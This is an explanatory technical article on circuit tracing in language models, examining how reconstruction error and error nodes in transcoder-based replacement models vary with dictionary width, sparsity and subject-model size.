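# Reconstruction error in replacement models: the effects of model size and dictionary width

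## Replacement models, reconstruction error and error nodes

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a language model produced a particular word on a particular prompt. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computation inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the version discussed here. They replace part of the model under study (the subject model) with a component whose units are easier to interpret, then trace how those units produce the output. Error terms account for whatever the new component fails to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these terms, so the more the output depends on them, the less the trace explains.

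Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other token positions to the vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds an output computed from that position's vector alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

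### Features and sparse dictionaries

Neurons are poor units for examining an MLP because many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons are often non-zero, so it is hard to tell when one is really active. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. Suppose the model represents each property of a text, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", as a direction in its activation space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, so a model that represents more than *n* properties has to let some directions overlap. Reading off one property then picks up some of the others, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe as interference.

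The interference is tolerable when properties are rarely active. For example, two such properties can share a single dimension, with positive values indicating the first and negative values the second. This fails only on the rare inputs where both occur. Shi and colleagues analyse a two-property case in which a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both properties almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained.

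A sparse dictionary is meant to undo this packing. It is an auxiliary network with one very wide hidden layer, trained on the subject model's activations while that model's weights stay fixed. An encoder maps an activation vector to a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. A decoder rebuilds a target vector as a weighted sum of directions, one for each non-zero entry. Each entry in the list is a feature, meaning a learned unit of the dictionary. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. The learned features may not match the properties the subject model really represents, but many of them are interpretable.

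Dictionaries differ in their inputs and outputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the activations at one place in the model from those same activations. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. This helps with tracing, because with SAEs the path from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next runs through the MLP's nonlinearity, whereas a transcoder bypasses it. A set of per-layer transcoders has a separate transcoder for each layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

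For a subject model with $L$ layers, let $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ be the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$ its output. The CLT computes

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}.$$

The first equation is the encoder, which gives the feature activations $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$. The second is the decoder, which sums over all features at layer $\ell$ or below. A per-layer transcoder keeps only the term with $\ell'=\ell$ (and usually adds constant bias terms). The function $\sigma$ enforces sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero, together with a training penalty on active features. TopK, the main alternative, keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest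 to zero. With either function, the main training objective is the squared difference between $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ and $\mathbf{y}^{\ell}$, summed over layers.

Letting features write to many layers helps when the subject model repeats similar computation across layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT collapsed them into features at layer 1. But a CLT has a much larger decoder, with 666 matrices for 36 layers, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders.

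### Width, L0 and reconstruction error

Dictionary width is the number of features, which authors count either per layer or over all layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the width of their CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, as 32,768, which is the number per layer and amounts to about 1.18 million in total. Ameisen and colleagues count over all layers, so their 10-million-feature CLT has roughly 590,000 in each of its 17 layers. Nominal width can also overstate the number of features in use. When Zhuo and colleagues trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32,768 features per layer, 41.2 percent of its features ended up dead, meaning they had not activated on about the last 8 million training tokens. That left around 19,000 live features per layer.

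L0 is the average number of features active per token. For a CLT, it normally counts features across all layers. For example, Zhuo and colleagues allow 360 active features per token, or ten per layer. When the design fixes the number, authors usually write it as *k*.

Reconstruction error is the squared error of the dictionary's output as a fraction of the target's variance, also known as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

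$$\mathrm{FVU}^{\ell} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y}^{\ell}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y}^{\ell}-\bar{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the mean output. Zero means a perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always returned the mean would score 1. The headline figure for a CLT is an average over layers, and it can hide a lot. With ten active features in every layer, Zhuo and colleagues measured about 5 to 12 percent in the first few layers and more than 40 percent in layers 15 to 19, for an average of 27.6 percent. They also drop tokens with extreme activation norms, nearly all of them the first token of a text, both in training and in evaluation. Since such tokens could weigh heavily in both halves of the fraction, figures from papers with different filters are not strictly comparable.

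Reconstruction error is hard to interpret without L0, because letting more features fire lowers the error. In the extreme case, with no sparsity requirement, the MLP's own neurons reproduce its output exactly, but they are the uninterpretable units that the dictionary was supposed to replace. Zhuo and colleagues varied *k* from 5 to 20 per layer at fixed width and found that each doubling of *k* lowered the error by about 9 percent of its value, close to the 11 percent they got from doubling the width. So a dictionary with lower error and higher L0 than another may just be at a different point on the same trade-off. Two dictionaries can be compared cleanly only when they have the same L0 or the same error, or when one is better on both.

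### From the replacement model to the attribution graph

A replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of the MLP output at every layer and computes attention as before. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers below, unlike anything in the dictionary's training data, and the errors compound from layer to layer. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the subject model on half of their test prompts. This is impressive for a network with none of its original MLPs, but it provides no basis for explaining what the subject model did on the other half.

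They therefore build a second object for each prompt, the local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method to Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, sets out the construction. One runs the subject model on the prompt and records three things: the attention patterns (how strongly each position attends to each other one), the denominators of the normalisation steps that rescale the residual stream, and the MLP outputs. The transcoders then take the place of the MLPs, and at every layer and token position one adds a fixed vector

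$$\mathbf{e}^{\ell} = \mathbf{y}^{\ell} - \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell},$$

the true MLP output minus the reconstruction. This is the residual error, which some papers call "dark matter". The attention patterns and denominators stay frozen at their recorded values.

This model matches the subject model exactly on the prompt it was built for. Both models start from the same token embeddings. The first layer's frozen attention has the same effect on them as in the subject model, so the first transcoder receives the same input as the MLP it replaces. Its output plus $\mathbf{e}^{1}$ equals the true MLP output by construction. The second layer therefore also starts from the correct residual stream. The same argument applies to each later layer, so the logits match too.

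This argument holds regardless of the dictionary's quality. If a dictionary always outputs zero, the error vectors are the complete MLP outputs, and the match is still exact. The match therefore shows only that the dictionary outputs and error vectors sum to the original MLP outputs. It also holds for only one prompt, because the error vectors are specific to that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Even on the prompt where they match, the two models can use different mechanisms.

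Freezing has a second purpose. With attention patterns and denominators held constant, everything between one feature and the next is linear, and the only nonlinearity left is the activation function of the features themselves. The input to each feature, before that function, is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution of node $u$ to node $v$ is

$$A_{v,u} = a_u\, w_{v,u},$$

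where $a_u$ is the activation of the source and $w_{v,u}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. (For a token or an error vector, the vector itself takes the place of the activation and its decoder direction.) Collecting these contributions gives the attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits and one error node for each layer and token position.

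Graphs have far fewer error nodes than feature nodes. On a 20-token prompt, the CLTs of Zhuo and colleagues would produce 7,200 feature nodes and 720 error nodes. However, each error node stands for everything the dictionary missed at one layer and token position, and it has outputs but no inputs. The missing part of an MLP output has causes in earlier layers of the subject model, but the local replacement model includes it only as a constant, calculated by subtraction, so those causes can't be traced. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, with the request spelled in scrambled capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal features came from.

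Freezing attention also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained, but this omission produces no error nodes. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head finds the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph for this prompt shows that the information came from "Sally" but not why the model attended there. The share of a graph that error nodes account for therefore measures only MLP reconstruction, and a graph without any error nodes could still omit the most important part of a computation.

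### Two scores for a graph

How much of the output depends on error nodes? Ameisen and colleagues answer with two scores, and both start from the same matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale, so that the edges into each node sum to 1:

$$\hat{A}_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}.$$

Longer routes come from multiplying the matrix by itself, and the normalised influence matrix adds up routes of every length:

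$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The sum is finite because the graph has no loops. Its entry $B_{v,u}$ is the total influence of $u$ on $v$, direct and indirect.

The matrix is easiest to understand as a random walk. Start at the output logit and step backwards, choosing among the inputs of the current node with probabilities given by $\hat{A}$. From a feature the walk always goes on. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so every walk ends at one or the other, and $B_{t,u}$ is the probability that a walk from logit $t$ passes through node $u$. The replacement score is the probability of ending at a token,

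$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{t,u},$$

with an average weighted by probability if the graph has several output logits. One minus this number is the error-node share.

The completeness score is more local. For each node one takes the fraction of its input that does not come from error nodes, and then averages these fractions over the nodes, weighted by their influence on the output:

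$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v b_v\left(1-\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{errors}}\hat{A}_{v,r}\right)}{\sum_v b_v}.$$

Here $b_v$ is the influence of node $v$ on the logit. The logit has no influence on itself in $B$, so its weight must be set separately. With a single output logit, the natural choice is 1. The pruning code in *Circuit Tracing* instead uses the logit's probability and scales the other influences by the same factor, which leaves the average unchanged.

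A graph with one feature illustrates the difference. The logit receives 0.9 of its input from the feature and 0.1 from an error node. The feature receives 0.7 of its input from tokens and 0.3 from another error node.

| Where the backward walk ends | Probability |
|---|---|
| At an error node, straight from the logit | 0.10 |
| At an error node, by way of the feature | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| At a token, by way of the feature | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |

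The replacement score is 0.63 and the error-node share is 0.37. The completeness score is a weighted average of the non-error fractions. The logit has a fraction of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a fraction of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, so the score is (0.9 + 0.63) / 1.9, or about 0.81.

That calculation averages over the two nodes that have inputs. Zhuo and colleagues' definition refers only to "nodes", so it is unclear whether the average should include tokens and error nodes. These have no inputs, and therefore no error inputs, so code that computes each fraction as one minus the error inputs would count them as fully explained. Including them this way raises completeness on the small graph to 2.53 / 2.9, or about 0.87. The replacement score is the same either way.

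Completeness credits each node for the share of its input that doesn't come from error nodes, while the replacement score counts only paths that avoid error nodes all the way to a token, so the gap between the two scores widens with depth. If the logit and four features in a row each take a tenth of their input from error nodes, completeness averaged over those five nodes is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. For the same reason, the shorter paths of a CLT raise its replacement score even where its reconstruction is no better. Completeness also falls less than the replacement score when the dictionary no longer fits the subject model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that after an edit to a single stored fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 (median) on prompts about that fact, and completeness by about 0.06.

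Some conventions can change either score without any change in the dictionary. Because the matrix uses absolute values, two error nodes that push a feature in opposite directions both count in full, even if they cancel. Researchers also usually prune a graph before interpreting it. Ameisen and colleagues count the deleted nodes as error, so a pruned graph scores lower than the full one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter version on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs, where only features the user has grouped count as explained. L0 also affects the scores, because more active features give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues use this to explain why their JumpReLU CLT had the second-best replacement score of four designs despite having the worst reconstruction error.

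Reconstruction error and error-node share therefore can't be converted directly into each other. Reconstruction error is a squared length averaged over a large body of text, while error-node share depends on how strongly the error vectors on one prompt line up with the directions that later features and the logits respond to. Squaring also makes errors look small. A reconstruction error of 20 percent corresponds to an error vector about 45 percent (the square root of 0.2) as long as the typical deviation of the MLP output from its mean.

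Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the residual error to dictionaries too small to hold a feature for every concept the subject model might represent. If this were the main cause, a larger subject model, which presumably represents more concepts, would leave more error at any given dictionary width, and a wider dictionary would reduce that error. Does the error-node share grow with the size of the subject model, and can a wider dictionary limit that growth?

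## Width sweeps on a single model

To isolate the effect of width, researchers train dictionaries of several widths on the same subject model and compare their errors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran the most useful sweep for a large model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they trained TopK SAEs with up to 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the network. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features without yet being specialised for next-token prediction. They scaled every activation vector to the same length so that all tokens count equally, and they reported error as the fraction of variance unexplained.

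### A joint law for width and sparsity

TopK sets L0 exactly, which makes it possible to vary width and sparsity separately. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with *k* between 32 and 512 until their error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to all of them:

$$L(n,k) = \exp\left(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \,\ln n\right) + \exp\left(\zeta + \eta \ln k\right)$$

$L$ is the reconstruction error and $n$ is the width. The fitted parameters in the first exponential are $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_n = -0.017$ and $\gamma = -0.042$. Those in the second are $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$.

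The formula is easier to read with *k* held fixed, because it then becomes a power law in width plus a constant:

$$L = A_k\, n^{-b_k} + F_k, \qquad A_k = 0.61\,k^{0.26}, \quad b_k = 0.017 + 0.042\ln k, \quad F_k = 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term is the part of the error that width can remove. $A_k$ sets its size and $b_k$, the width exponent, sets how fast it shrinks. Most of the exponent comes from $\gamma$, the interaction between width and sparsity. Since $\gamma$ is negative, extra width helps more when more features can fire at once. A larger *k* also lowers the first term for every dictionary of practical interest, because at any width above about 500 features the interaction outweighs the positive $\beta_k$, which alone would make reconstruction worse as *k* grows.

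The error floor, $F_k$, doesn't depend on width and depends only weakly on *k*. Doubling the number of active features lowers the floor by about 6 percent of its value. Halving it would take roughly 3,500 times as many active features, far outside the range where the law applies. Gao and colleagues restrict the law to small *k* because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 768 dimensions, the trends already bend at *k* = 512, and many of the learned features fire on a large share of tokens.

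### How much width a given error requires

The formula can be solved for the width that a target error requires. The widths below are calculated from the published constants, not measured.

At *k* = 128 the width exponent is 0.221 and the floor is 0.177. The predicted error at 16 million features is 0.231, and the floor makes up about three quarters of that error. Reaching an error of 0.25 takes about 4 million features. Reaching 0.20 takes about 800 million, nearly two hundred times as many, and no width reaches 0.17 because it is below the floor.

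| Active features per token (*k*) | Width exponent | Error floor | Predicted error at 16 million features | Width for an error of 0.25 | Width for an error of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.30 | 1 billion | effectively out of reach |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.23 | 4 million | 800 million |
| 512 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 0.19 | 280,000 | 4.5 million |

At *k* = 32, an error of 0.20 is practically at the floor. Increasing the number of active features from 128 to 512 reduces an error of 0.20 by as much as widening the dictionary by a factor of about 180, but it also gives the attribution graph four times as many feature nodes to interpret.

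The gain from each doubling also shrinks as the dictionary grows. At *k* = 128, the fit implies that doubling the width cuts the error by 8 percent starting from 32,768 features, 5 percent from one million and 3 percent from 16 million. Zhuo and colleagues' figure of 11 percent per doubling, for CLTs on Qwen3-8B, came from dictionaries whose per-layer widths were at the narrow end of this range, so it would be risky to assume that the same rate continues for many more doublings.

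The published constants are rounded to two or three decimal places, and that rounding alone means the 800 million could be anything from about 400 million to 1.6 billion. When the target is close to the floor, a small change in the floor causes a large change in the width.

The data behind the fit are a bigger problem. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues plot the joint law on a width axis marked at 10,000 and 100,000 features. They left the 16-million-feature SAE out of the series because they lacked the compute to train it to convergence. Even the 0.23 in the table is therefore an extrapolation by well over a factor of ten, and the 800 million is another factor of 48 beyond that.

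The floor is also an inference from the shape of a curve, since nobody has trained a dictionary wide enough to reach it. Gao and colleagues did not expect to find one, because an unlimited number of features could cover the activation space so densely that a single active feature reproduced any vector. The reconstruction would then be perfect but useless, so the floor can't hold at infinite width. They added a constant to describe a flattening that the power law alone doesn't capture, since the fits were substantially worse without it. They suggest that part of the activations may be noise with little or no structure for a dictionary to exploit.

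A second fit in the same paper gives a different value. For SAEs trained to the lowest error at a given compute budget, Gao and colleagues report

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the training compute of the SAE as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The constant is 0.09, about half the floor of the joint law at *k* = 128. If one spent as much compute on the SAE as OpenAI spent on GPT-4 itself ($C = 1$), this formula would give an error of 0.146. That is below the joint law's floor for every *k* in the table, although the joint law is meant to describe the best the method can do with unlimited training.

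The two formulas can't both be right that far out. They probably conflict because a slow power law with a low floor and a faster one with a high floor look much alike over the range where there are data. I therefore read the joint law's floor as evidence of strongly diminishing returns, but treat its exact value as uncertain by perhaps a factor of two.

### Training to convergence or to a compute budget

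The two formulas correspond to two ways of running a sweep. In the first, one trains each dictionary until its error stops falling, however much compute that takes. In the second, one fixes a compute budget and looks for the combination of width and training length that gives the lowest error. Developers of language models usually do the second, because they care only about prediction quality.

Gao and colleagues consider the second approach questionable for dictionaries because the purpose of training is to obtain the features, and reconstruction is only a means of getting them. A wider dictionary also has more ways to choose its *k* active features, so it can more easily reach a lower error without having better features. As a compromise, they train past the compute-optimal point but stop before full convergence.

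Training to convergence takes more tokens and compute as the dictionary width $n$ grows. The number of training tokens needed rose roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4 and $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small. Training compute is roughly proportional to width times tokens, so for GPT-4 it grows as about $n^{1.65}$. At that rate, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. This scaling can't continue forever, because if tokens grow more slowly than width, there is less training data per feature, and at some point there would be too little to learn from.

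Those tokens need not all be new. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found that quality depends mainly on the number of unique activations in the training set. Past a fairly small number, replaying stored activations preserved both reconstruction and interpretability about as well as collecting fresh ones. They tested this across several dictionary sizes on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models. Replaying activations reduces the storage needed to train wide dictionaries, but the dictionary must still process every replayed token, so most of the training compute remains.

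Dead features, which have stopped activating, are another obstacle because they waste compute and raise the error. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of the features in a wide SAE died without countermeasures. They fixed most of this by starting each encoder direction parallel to the matching decoder direction and by adding a small loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The added term gives dead features a training signal, so they can become useful again. In the 16-million-feature SAE, only 7 percent were dead.

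That SAE was trained on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream at the one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the rest of the network run as usual. In an often-quoted result, the next-token prediction loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

They preferred this measure to the more common one, which compares the damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on the common measure, but zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The 10 percent figure distorts in the other direction. Loss falls slowly as pretraining compute rises, so a tenfold cut in compute corresponds to a much smaller relative increase in loss. The figure means that a reconstruction at one layer, by one of the widest SAEs anyone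 had trained, set the model back by roughly one generation, not that the SAE captured a tenth of what GPT-4 does.

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, a summary of the work for a general audience, adds that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. The joint law suggests that such a dictionary would do little to reduce average error. At *k* = 128, going from a billion features to a trillion lowers the predicted error only from 0.199 to 0.182. The two claims are compatible because a feature for a very rare concept may matter a great deal on the few texts that mention it but barely affect the average over all text.

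### Anthropic's sweeps and the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Anthropic had published scaling laws for SAEs two months earlier in *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a collection of preliminary results. Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They varied the number of features and the number of training steps, and recorded the lowest loss for each compute budget.

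Their loss was a weighted sum of the squared error and an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the feature activations and pushes most of them towards zero. The results are hard to convert into a width requirement because a lower loss can mean a better reconstruction, smaller activations or both, and L0 can also change. Anthropic mentions cases where halving the number of features and training for twice as long changed the squared error and the penalty by less than 1 percent but cut L0 by 30 percent. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by using TopK.

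A small table in the same collection shows how much factors other than width matter. Every SAE in the table has 131,072 features and the same training length, and they differ only in the subject model, the place in the model and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

| Activations reconstructed | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP of a one-layer model | 3.1% error, L0 of 100 | 6.6%, L0 of 39 | 13.1%, L0 of 20 |
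| MLP in layer 2 of a four-layer model | 6.8%, L0 of 264 | 12.5%, L0 of 70 | 18.5%, L0 of 26 |
| Residual stream at layer 2 of a four-layer model | 9.5%, L0 of 82 | 16.3%, L0 of 33 | 25.5%, L0 of 9 |

At a single width, the error ranges from 3 to 25 percent. By comparison, the joint law for GPT-4 at *k* = 128 gives a drop from 0.34 to 0.23 when the width rises from 131,072 to 16 million. The claim that "a dictionary of 131,072 features leaves 10 percent error" therefore cannot be interpreted without the subject model, the location and L0.

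A month later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), from the same group, applied the method to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each had fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65 percent of the variance, so the reconstruction error was at most 35 percent. Because they give one bound for all three SAEs, readers can't work out how much the extra width reduced the error.

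They did find that loss fell approximately as a power law in compute when they chose width and training length optimally. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used these curves to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-feature run that would minimise loss at a fixed compute budget. In Gao and colleagues' terms, this is compute-optimal training, so the SAE's error probably isn't the lowest that its width allows.

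Much of the nominal width also went unused. About 2 percent of the features in the smallest SAE were dead, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, where dead means that a feature did not activate on a sample of 10 million tokens. This leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. The largest SAE was nominally 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. (Some of the dead ones may simply have been very rare, since a feature for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would usually fail this test.)

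The training method caused part of the problem. L1 penalties shrink all activations, including the ones that should be large, which adds to the error. Gao and colleagues also found that, at an L0 of 128, error fell faster with width for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with an L1 penalty. In a later replication, Anthropic found that TopK SAEs had lower error than its standard SAEs at a given L0. A width exponent therefore depends on the training method as well as the subject model, and better methods could improve on the exponents above.

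### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues report that the less often a concept occurs, the wider a dictionary must be before it has a feature for that concept. The training objective offers a reason. A feature lowers the average error by roughly the amount it reduces error when it fires, multiplied by how often it fires. When the number of features is limited, the average error is therefore lowest if they represent common concepts and broad categories that cover many rare ones.

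Two features from the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs are consistent with this. One in the 1-million-feature SAE responds to popular tourist attractions in general, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. One in the 34-million-feature SAE responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge alone. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a narrower dictionary may represent a specific concept through a more general feature, leaving the difference between the two in the residual error.

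This matters for attribution graphs because each graph covers one prompt. If a concept occurs once in ten million tokens, leaving it out of the dictionary hardly changes the average reconstruction error. But on a prompt about that concept, the missing feature could be the most important node in the graph, and an error node would take its place. So wider dictionaries can keep improving graphs on specialised prompts even after average error flattens out. The joint law describes only average error, so it doesn't capture this improvement.

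There is some evidence that wider dictionaries also improve on measures other than error. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tested whether individual features matched 61 known properties, such as the language of a text or the occupation of the person it describes, and wider SAEs generally did better. But Goodfire, an interpretability company, found no such gain in a more recent test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Across a 16-fold range of widths and an 8-fold range of training data, the quality of its probes stayed between 0.775 and 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fairly narrow dictionary may already have features for common properties, in which case probing for those properties would miss any benefit for rare ones.

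### From one layer to a replacement model

The joint law covers a single place in the residual stream, but a replacement model needs a dictionary for every MLP, which affects both the error and the width. An SAE only has to compress its input, whereas a transcoder also has to imitate the MLP's computation, which adds another source of error. Their targets also differ, since the residual stream contains the sum of everything earlier layers have written, while an MLP output is one layer's addition. There is no reason to expect the same floor or exponent for both, and even within the residual stream the error varies from layer to layer.

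Sixteen million features per layer would total about 600 million in a 36-layer model. A CLT might need fewer, since one feature can serve many layers, but a fit to a single layer can't be used to estimate how many fewer. It also doesn't show how errors combine. The 10 percent figure comes from a network with one imperfect reconstruction and every other layer working normally, whereas errors compound in a full replacement model.

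Prompt length is also a limitation. Gao and colleagues trained and tested on contexts of only 64 tokens, and they found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream holds more features when more text precedes the token. The error on a prompt of several hundred tokens could well be higher than their law predicts.

The constants in the joint law are specific to GPT-4. Gao and colleagues repeated the sweep on smaller models from the same family and found that larger subject models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error.

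## Comparisons between models of different sizes

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a series of models of increasing size, ending with GPT-4. The models shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, which made them unusually good subjects for this comparison. They trained every SAE at the same relative depth and kept *k* at 32. SAEs for larger models needed more features to reach a given error. The width exponent was also worse for larger models, so each doubling of the width removed less of their error.

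This result appears as a plot, with no exponents in the text, so it shows that the required dictionary width grows with the number of parameters but not how quickly.

Larger models have a lower exponent, so they need increasingly more features than smaller models as the error target gets stricter. This is the more troubling half of the result, because researchers could plan for a fixed multiple, such as three times as many features at every level of error. The joint law puts GPT-4's exponent at 0.163 for *k* = 32, so halving the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many features. A smaller model with a hypothetical exponent of 0.20 would need 32 times as many. Halving the error again would bring the totals to about 5,000 and 1,000 times the original width.

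Holding *k* fixed may itself put larger models at a disadvantage, because their activation vectors have more dimensions. For vectors pointing in random directions, 32 fixed orthogonal directions capture 6.25 percent of the variance in 512 dimensions, but only 0.8 percent in 4,096. A trained dictionary captures far more, because real activations have structure and the dictionary uses different features for each token. But as the number of dimensions grows, the same number of features captures a smaller share of any unstructured part of the activations.

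*ScopeSAE* (2026) instead scales *k* with the size of the residual stream across four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the number of active features stays a similar fraction of the model's capacity. Its SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 64 active features for 2,048 dimensions. The same ratio would give 32 active features for Qwen3-0.6B and 160 for Qwen3-14B. In the joint law, raising *k* from 32 to 128 raises GPT-4's exponent to 0.221, so this rule would probably offset some of the loss in larger models. For circuit tracing, though, a fixed *k* is a sensible basis for comparison, because every active feature is a node that somebody may have to interpret.

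### Anthropic's two cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues provide a comparison that involves whole replacement models. They trained CLTs of several widths on their 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable production model. The largest CLT for each compares as follows:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
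| L0, all layers | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining data | pretraining and finetuning data |
| Sparsity penalty as width grew | constant | increased |

Haiku's CLT had three times as many features and 2.7 times as many active ones, yet its error was nearly twice as high. Measured by length, the typical error rose from about 34 to 47 percent of the MLP output's typical deviation from its mean.

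The two runs differ in several ways besides the size of the subject model. One is training length, but that is probably not the main reason their reconstruction errors differ. Haiku's CLT was trained on about 530 tokens per feature, compared with 300 for the other CLT. By the rule Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4, a dictionary three times as wide needs about twice as many tokens, and Haiku's CLT was trained on more than five times as many. That rule comes from SAEs, however, and a larger model might need more training at any given width.

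The sparsity penalty also differed. With a constant penalty, L0 stayed roughly fixed as the CLTs grew on the 18-layer model but rose with width on Haiku, so Ameisen and colleagues increased the penalty for Haiku's larger CLTs. The stronger penalty increased reconstruction error, so part of the 21.7 percent reflects a choice in favour of sparser graphs. But Haiku's L0 was above 88 even with that penalty, and lowering it to 88 would have increased the error further. The gap at equal sparsity is therefore probably wider than the gap in the table.

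The 18-layer model was only pretrained, whereas Haiku's CLT had to cover both ordinary text and finetuning data. Some of the extra error in Haiku's CLT may also come from this wider range of text, or from changes finetuning made to the model, rather than from Haiku's size.

Both L0 and the number of features are totals over all layers, so they depend on depth. The CLT for the 18-layer model has about five active features per layer, out of roughly 590,000. Anthropic has not disclosed how many layers Haiku has. If it had 45, for example, its CLT would also have about five active features per layer, out of roughly 670,000. The two dictionaries would then be similar in each layer. The error would still have nearly doubled, but that would be less surprising than it seems from the total number of features.

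Qwen3-8B provides a rough third data point. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT for that model had an error of 27.6 percent. Adjusting this to the width and sparsity of the 18-layer model's CLT, using the rates they measured for width and *k*, gives about 19 percent, well above 11.5 percent. This estimate may be too low, because the gain from each doubling of the width shrinks as dictionaries grow. The adjustment also doesn't account for differences in architecture, training data or the filtering of unusual tokens, so it is at best weak support for the same trend.

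Anthropic's equal-width SAEs from April 2024 fit the same pattern. With the medium sparsity penalty, the SAE for an MLP in the four-layer model had nearly twice the error of the SAE for the one-layer model's MLP, even though it had more active features. But both models are tiny, and the MLP in a one-layer model may be unusually easy to reconstruct because no earlier MLP has processed its input.

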